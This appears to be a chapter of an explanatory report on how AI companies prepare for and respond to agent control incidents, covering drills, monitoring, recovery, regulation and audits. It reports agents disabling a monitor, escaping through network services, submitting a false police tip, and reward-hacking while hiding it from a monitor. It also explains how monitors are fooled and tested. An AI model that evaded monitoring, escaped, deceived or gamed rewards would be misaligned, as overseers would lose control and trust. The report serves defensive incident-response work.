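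The order of training also matters. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of training for security analysts, distinguishes skill with particular tools from more lasting skills such as approaching an incident, finding the important data and connecting evidence. The researchers built exercises that don't depend on any one tool and watched trainees work through them. Such observation can show how people reason but not how much they remember a year later. Still, it makes sense to teach newcomers how to investigate first and how to use the shutdown console in the week before their first shift, because they will need it soon and the company is less likely to change it before then.

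Deputies need practice leading. If the commander leads three of the four exercises in a year, the deputy leads only once a year and has time to forget what she learned. If they alternate, each leads two. The commander should stay away from the two that the deputy leads, because if he is in the room, she will probably look to him before giving an order.

Teams can lose knowledge within hours when shifts change. OpenAI's on-call staff had identified the agents' message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge on 5 July did not know about it. A list of closed alerts would not have helped them much, so a handover note should also record what the outgoing person did not settle, for example: "One agent contacted an unlisted address at 22:10. I think it was a software update. I haven't checked whether other runs did the same. If it happens again, pause the run." The incoming engineer could then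 begin the shift by stopping one harmless agent, which takes two minutes and shows whether she still has permission to do so.

A larger on-call rota allows more rest but gives each engineer less experience, so drills have to provide the missing practice. Suppose there are 24 serious alerts a year. With four engineers, each spends 13 weeks a year on call and handles six alerts. With twelve, each spends just over four weeks on call and handles two.

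Too small a rota may increase turnover. *SoK* (2026), a review of what influences incident response, cites Czerwinski's work on the causes of burnout among cyber incident responders. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for people who respond to AI agent incidents. A company can at least count how often alerts wake each person, how many of those alerts were false, and how many people ask to leave the rota. If false alarms cause most of the wake-ups, better alert rules may keep more people than another hire would.

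### Practice that automation takes away

Responders can also lose a skill even while working every day, if software does the difficult part for them. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study of 19 experienced doctors who used AI to help find growths in the bowel. After 12 weeks, their rate of finding growths without the AI had fallen by 21 per cent. The study compared the same kind of work before and after, without a randomly assigned control group, so other changes may have contributed.

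AI companies now use models to read transcripts and sort alerts, so human reviewers mainly see cases that a model has already marked as suspicious. Reviewers may get worse at recognising an escape that no model has marked, and the decline would stay hidden as long as the monitor worked. But a monitor can stop working, as one did at OpenAI in 2026 when coding agents switched it off.

*The enrichment paradox* reports that students who got hints from an AI tutor but no direct answers avoided the decline entirely, which suggests a way to use AI without losing the skill. A company could apply this by hiding the monitor's verdict in one review out of ten until the reviewer has recorded her own. It should do this only with old transcripts, since nobody should withhold information from a responder during a live alert.

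*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* outlines a study that could measure the effect. Researchers would test staff before the automation arrives, plant errors in their later work, and randomly give some teams extra training to replace the lost practice. They would have to measure what people learned, because people can learn different amounts from the same hours of training. A company can do something similar on a small scale by asking each reviewer twice a year to find ten planted escapes without help. If a reviewer finds eight in January and five in July, she needs more practice, even if she has processed many transcripts in between.

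### When an old skill becomes wrong

Resuscitation and nuclear power are imperfect comparisons because what people practise on changes slowly. Cardiac arrests next year will need the same chest compressions as they did last year. Guidelines and equipment do change. Some older CPR studies are hard to compare with new ones because the guidelines were different, and in January 2025 the NRC retired its indicator for warning sirens because it expected local authorities to replace them with a national alert system. But trainers usually have months or years to prepare for such changes, whereas an AI company can take just an afternoon to replace the program that starts its agents.

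A responder's skill can therefore fail in two ways. If it has faded, she loses time looking up the command. If it is out of date, she enters the old command at once, sees the agents stop and closes the alert, but the new program restarts them ten minutes later. More practice would have helped with the faded skill, but it would have made her faster and more confident in a step that no longer works if the skill was out of date.

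Trainers often have people keep practising a task after they get it right, so that the response becomes automatic. Arthur and colleagues give good reasons for this, although their data were too limited to show much effect. Automatic responses suit CPR, where the correct response stays the same. For a shutdown, engineers should make a habit only of the steps that stay the same when the platform changes, such as checking the network log after every stop.

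The same researchers found that people tested under the conditions in which they had learned lost 0.94 standard deviations, while people tested under different conditions lost 2.07. The larger figure comes from only four results, so it is very uncertain. Still, it suggests that a new console could set back an engineer who practised last week more than a long break would.

Quarterly practice alone isn't enough, because the platform may change the day after a session. Whoever changes it should list the shutdown steps affected, and every engineer on the rota should practise those steps before the change goes live. The practice should include the old command, so that engineers see it fail and have to find the agents that are still running. Afterwards the company should disable the old command and have it display the new procedure, so that an engineer who types it from habit learns immediately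 that it no longer works.

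## Government practices and audit laws for AI incident readiness

Companies that build AI agents have mostly decided for themselves how often to practise a shutdown and who checks the result. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA gave them official advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The agencies call AI "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order requires the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov. It does not imply any particular level of capability.

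The ten voluntary practices cover five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. They are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA and its partners had already published guidance on adopting agents in May, although National Law Review calls this document the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents.

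A Russian summary, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), points out that the practices contain no fundamentally new methods of protection and don't rank the five stages. They work as a checklist, and a company short of time will probably start with the items it can finish at a desk, such as an inventory, and leave the ones that interrupt training until last.

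### What counts as a control incident

An SI control incident is a significant uninstructed action that breaks explicit or implicit limits set to define the agent's task or to keep people in charge. Implicit limits matter in cases like the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, but any reasonable person would have understood that the agent shouldn't invent a witness. Whether one false tip is "significant" is debatable.

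The failed escape attempt in OpenAI's logs of 8 May would probably count as a near-miss. The agencies' examples of control incidents go beyond computer break-ins and include moving machinery without permission, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

The definition leaves out actions that an attacker causes, including through a hidden backdoor in the model. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays an objection from an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security. The objection is that responders rarely know an agent's intent during an incident, but do know whose credentials it used, what those credentials allowed and what it did. This is sound, although BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in emphasizing credentials. Classification should therefore wait until the agent has stopped.

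National Law Review expects the definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. A company may therefore prefer to call an event a near-miss, or to blame an attacker, so it should record the facts of the event before anyone classifies it.

### Severity scores, drills and approval

The agencies recommend that organisations score the severity of incidents, hold drills, give outsiders a way to report problems and use independent auditors. A severity score helps at night only if staff can work it out quickly from what they know. An invented scale could give one point for each "yes" or "don't know":

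1. Did an agent go beyond its written limits?
2. Did more than one agent do so?
3. Did any of them reach a system outside the test?
4. Did any of them touch the monitoring, the logs or the stop mechanism?
5. Could it still be happening?

The engineer pauses the run when the score reaches three. OpenAI's responders on 27 June would have scored five, since they knew that several agents were using the package service to reach other machines and could not have ruled out a yes to the fourth question. The police tip would have scored perhaps two if someone had seen it the same day, and could have waited for a review in the morning. The engineer can also use the score to decide how far to extend a stop. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that, depending on severity, the agencies advise also suspending the training or testing of similar agents.

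The five questions are based on the incidents of 2026, so they will fit those incidents better than future ones. After every incident and near-miss, the company should check whether the scale gave a high enough score and add a question if it did not. It can also have every engineer on the rota score the same ten alerts. If two engineers' scores for the same alert differ by two points, a question is probably unclear.

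The agencies also want senior leaders to approve the risk before a run starts or resumes. One risk assessment can cover several runs, which saves work but lets an approval go out of date. Leaders might approve a series of runs in January, and by May the agents might have two more tools and permission to change files. To prevent this, the assessment should state the model, tools, permissions and number of agents it covers, and the software that launches runs should block any run that exceeds them.

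### Testing the monitors

Under the detection practices, operators watch the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. They keep agents away from the monitoring and its logs, and attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. They also treat whatever an agent writes as a possible attempt to manipulate the model that reads it.

In Anthropic's Mythos 5 case, the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated led a monitor to miss nearly all of the harmful actions, though there is no evidence that the model was trying to manipulate anyone. A red team can test a monitor for this weakness by taking a transcript it handles correctly, adding a persuasive but false explanation, and checking whether the verdict changes.

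Clubic reports that the agencies advise using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, so that they can check each other. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each of two monitors misses 20 of 100 planted escapes and their mistakes are unrelated, about four will get past both. If they mostly miss the same escapes, 15 might get past both, and the second monitor would catch only five of the 20 that the first missed. A company can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same planted escapes.

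According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also want shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. This is one of the more useful items, because a broken monitor produces no alerts, and that can be mistaken for normal operation. A simple drill is to switch off the monitor of a harmless run without telling the engineer on call, and measure how long the agents keep working.

### Checks before a restart

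Recovery is the practice OpenAI most needed before its restart on 7 July. Before agents resume work, the operator should rebuild the environment from verified copies and patch or report the flaws the agents used. It should check that the monitors, logs, network and permission limits, and shutdown mechanisms work, and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. It should then record who decided to restart and what risk remains.

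Staff can check whether the controls would have caught the incident by replaying it in any of three ways. They can give the recorded transcripts to the new monitor and see whether it raises an alert. They can repeat the recorded actions in a closed copy of the rebuilt system and see whether it blocks them. Or they can give the same model the same task again under close watch and see what it does.

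At OpenAI on 6 July, repeating the recorded actions would probably have shown that the known weak points were closed, but only running the model again could have revealed the unknown flaw, and that would have taken luck.

According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop noted that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. One uneventful run therefore proves little. If a model tries to escape in one run out of ten, staff need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen. If it tries in one run out of a hundred, they need 299. A developer that normally runs tens of thousands of agents can manage 299 runs, but each must last as long as the original agent's run.

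Replaying transcripts is a weak test, because engineers who adjust a monitor to catch a known incident will usually succeed. OpenAI's claim about its July monitoring has the same weakness. Someone outside the monitoring team should therefore write variations with a different route, target and explanation, and keep them secret until the test. If the monitor catches the original but misses half of the variations, the company has only fixed it for an incident that is unlikely to recur in the same form.

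### Training-safe recovery

If an incident happens during training, the repair can also affect what the model learns. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which means the repair should not reinforce the behaviour behind the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose an agent gets onto the internet, copies the answer to its task and receives full marks. If staff block that access and continue from the latest checkpoint, the model keeps whatever it learned from the reward. They should remove the affected attempts from training and return to a checkpoint from before the first of them. Finding the first affected attempt requires a look-back review. If the run is in its ninth week and the review traces the behaviour to the third, going back loses six weeks of computing, so staff will be tempted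 to settle for a later checkpoint.

Punishing an agent for cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Suppose a solved task earns 1 point, an honest failure earns nothing, and staff subtract 4 points whenever a monitor catches the agent cheating. The monitor catches 80 per cent of cheating agents that write down their plan and 20 per cent of those that don't.

| What the agent does | Average reward |
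|---|---|
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −2.2 |
| Cheats without writing it down | 1 − 0.2 × 4 = +0.2 |
| Fails honestly | 0 |

Training would now favour hidden cheating. A penalty of 6 points would lower its average to −0.2, but if the model became better at hiding and the monitor caught only 10 per cent of cases, the average would rise to +0.4. The figures are invented and the example assumes that cheating always solves the task, but it shows why a larger penalty is an unreliable fix.

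It is safer to change the task so that cheating earns no reward, and to keep at least one monitor whose verdicts never affect the rewards. Even that monitor can influence training indirectly. If engineers try five repairs and keep the one that produces the fewest alerts, they may have picked the model that best hides its cheating. Network records are a useful check because an agent that doesn't state its plan still has to send traffic to reach the internet.

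OpenAI avoided the problem after its September incident by deciding never to resume training the model involved. That is probably the safest choice and also the most expensive, so few companies will make it for a minor incident.

### Organisations attacked by someone else's agent

An executive of Mitiga, which sells security services, argues in TechRadar that the document neglects the victims. It mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate agents, but he lists victims from incidents disclosed between July and October, and none of them was doing either when an agent reached it. He also objects that the document leaves identity out of the layers it tells operators to monitor. Identity here means the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act on other people's systems. Those systems keep their own logs, which the agent doesn't write.

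The complaint about victims is only partly fair. To the organisation under attack, the event is an intrusion. Guidance on intrusions has existed for decades, and CISA published a playbook in January 2025. Under the October practices, operators should also notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, even if only as a stepping stone, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. This helps a victim only if the operator can find the right person and the victim still has its own logs. The executive recommends keeping logs longer than the usual 90 days and making sure AI companies know whom to contact, both of which cost little. The SANS Institute suggests deciding in advance whom to call, what evidence to request and what to tell customers if a supplier's internal test breaks in.

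The point about credentials is stronger. One practice tells operators to revoke the credentials they control, which leaves the rest to whoever issued them. Lebanon24's summary gives the example of OpenCode, a coding service that told some customers their keys for outside AI providers had been exposed. The company said 1.4 per cent of users were affected, and some users reported unauthorised charges of up to 1,700 dollars in one night. Only the account holder could cancel such a key with the provider, and the holder might not know it had leaked. Mitiga and BeyondTrust sell products for this problem, but Saul, whose team at AWS handles real incidents, found the same gap in the inventories he saw.

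### NIST's plan to revise its main guidance

NIST Internal Report 8621 describes the agency's broader plans and summarizes the workshop it held on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to update SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. NIST is also considering a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that can cause harm.

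The division follows the one between the AI system as target and as source, so the first steps should be identical in both parts.

Workshop participants found that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that works through several connected services. ExecutiveGov reports that they saw a need to base containment on what an agent has permission to reach. For an agent with access to email, a customer database and a payment service, a playbook would then list three permissions to withdraw, each with a tested command, instead of one server to disconnect. Participants also asked for exercises about agent failures and for contracts that give customers audit rights and access to evidence.

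Keeping more evidence conflicts with privacy, because prompts and tool records can contain personal data. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile their deletion rules with the new practices before an incident. It also advises them to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that the findings stay confidential in court. Confidentiality could undermine the after-action report if engineers never see it. A company can keep the legal analysis confidential and still give every engineer on the rota the timeline and the list of corrections.

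The road map sets no deadlines. Nelson and colleagues published the current revision in 2025, thirteen years after the previous one. If the next takes even two years, agents will have changed several times before it appears. NIST plans a standing group to exchange lessons and identify gaps, possibly through tabletop exercises. That group could issue short updates between revisions.

### What the laws require

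*What went wrong* (Gold, July 2026) contrasted the strict rules for biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses with the lack of rules to prevent AI agents from escaping. AI laws already covered some incidents, but mainly by requiring developers to publish plans and file reports.

| Rules | Plan | Deadline for reporting an incident | Rehearsal or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | A published framework that covers the response to critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No shutdown drill |
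| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | A published safety framework | 72 hours | No shutdown drill |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose AI | A safety and security framework, for developers that sign the code | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Adversarial testing of the most capable models, but no shutdown drill |
| The October practices (voluntary) | Shutdown policies and risk assessments | Existing legal deadlines, with further reports voluntary | Drills, and a check of the shutdown mechanism before a restart |

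The EU's adversarial testing comes closest to proving performance, but it only tests how a model behaves when someone attacks or provokes it. A developer could do this testing well and still take five hours to stop a run.

The definitions also limit what developers must report. As signed, SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have to qualify in another way, for example if a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether it met that test. Near-misses, which offer lessons without the harm of a full incident, are even less likely to qualify.

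A developer can also meet a reporting deadline after a very slow response, because the deadline usually runs from discovery. OpenAI determined on 20 July that it was connected to the Hugging Face attack and made this public the next day, well within 72 hours, but containment had taken at least 281 hours. In May, the Frontier Model Forum warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against assuming that reporting mandates can substitute for the ability to respond. The Forum's members are AI developers, which have an interest in lighter reporting rules, but OpenAI's July timeline supports the warning.

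Incident reports also let victims protect themselves and let regulators see whether several companies share a fault, as Irregular's customers did. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Senator Edward Markey has proposed a five-member board without regulatory powers to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, according to ExecutiveGov. The board could examine a company's decisions, such as OpenAI's on 27 June, which the outside investigators did not cover.

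Illinois's SB 315 goes further than requiring a plan or a report by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. If the length of cyber tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling at the rate AISI estimates, it will by then be roughly seven times its level at the end of 2026. The audits will provide evidence about containment only if the auditors examine it.

The White House accord of September 2026 has already contributed to OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, more than a year before the first audits in Illinois. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that drops an assessor breaks only a promise, not a law. The October practices may gain more force than the accord without any new law, because National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. A plaintiff could then argue that a company acted unreasonably if it knew of the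 practices and had never held a drill.

### Paperwork or performance

An auditor needs more preparation to watch a shutdown than to read a company's procedure for one, and the test may interrupt work, but supporters of testing argue that the document alone proves little. In FedScoop, Hsu writes that a completed assessment can't establish whether current defences and response procedures will work together. She wants exercises with agreed criteria that record how long decisions took and whether containment stopped the attacker, and her company, AttackIQ, sells such tests.

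The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that a system can be wrong even when its paperwork is correct. An auditor who read Anthropic's prompt for the tests at Irregular would have found "no internet access" where it should be, although the machines were online.

Still, auditors have good reasons to examine documents. They can't judge whether an engineer stopped a run in time unless the company has set a limit, or whether the right person approved a restart unless a rule names that person. Saul observes that teams that respond well did the governance work beforehand and are not faster than others. Documents also cover a whole year rather than the single night of a test. A company may also put its best engineer on call the week of a live test, and a badly prepared test may damage a real training run.

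Auditors could use documents to find out what the company promises and then count the decisions that people make correctly and on time, as the nuclear regulator does.

The October practices, as The Vanguard USA describes them, say outside auditors should assess the protocols for control, monitoring and incident detection. "Control" could include the stop mechanism, but a company could also hire an auditor for detection alone and say it follows the advice. Japan's AI Safety Institute makes both observability and controllability evaluation criteria in its framework for responding to AI incidents. It warns that without them an organisation may misjudge how far an incident has spread and shut down more than it needs to. An audit should therefore also count unnecessary shutdowns.

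### What a readiness audit would have to observe

Suppose an auditor has three days at an AI company. On the first day, she reads the playbook, the on-call rota and the last two after-action reports, and lists the company's claims. She then chooses when to test each claim. One senior manager knows the dates, and the agents in the tests are harmless.

| What the company claims | What the auditor does | What would be a failure |
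|---|---|---|
| The engineer on call can pause any run | Triggers an alert at night and times the response | No pause within the company's own limit |
| A stop ends everything the agents started | Reads the network log and the queues after the stop | Any action by an agent after the limit |
| Staff know where every copy of a model runs | Compares their list with the computing clusters' records | A running copy that isn't on the list |
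| New controls would have caught the last incident | Replays it with the details changed | No alert, or an alert that nobody receives |
| Partners are reachable at any hour | Calls two of them at night | Nobody who may stop the test answers |
| The company has corrected earlier faults | Repeats a drill that once failed | The same fault |

The third test takes an afternoon and doesn't interrupt anything. It would have been useful at OpenAI, which found one more running checkpoint six days after staff had reported the shutdown complete.

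One successful drill could be luck, so the auditor also has to find out whether the company keeps testing when she isn't there. Suppose it changed a model, tool or permission 100 times during the year and should have repeated a drill after each change. She picks ten changes at random from the engineering records, rather than from a list the response team has prepared, and asks for the drill results. If the company skipped 20 of the 100 drills, she has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. If it skipped only five, the chance is about 42 per cent, and she would need a larger sample.

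The auditor should also pick one outside evaluation from several months earlier and ask for its configuration, its network connections and the name of the person who approved it. If staff can answer within an hour, a look-back review could start the same day. If they have to search old messages for a week, the logs at the other end of those connections may be gone before they finish. SC Media's commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", modeled on the records that companies keep when they change production software. An evaluator that later discovers it set up the environment incorrectly could then identify which customers' runs used the faulty configuration.

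The auditor's independence also needs protection, because the company normally pays her and can choose someone else the next year. METR and Redwood's investigators took no payment for their work at OpenAI, but a yearly audit of every large developer can't depend on volunteers. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list, or at least require a company to explain why it replaced one.

Hsu recommends that reports state which systems the testers examined, when, and what they left out. An audit result should also lapse when the system it describes is no longer in use. If in March a company replaces the program that stops its agents, a February audit doesn't cover the new program, even though the next audit isn't due for eleven months.
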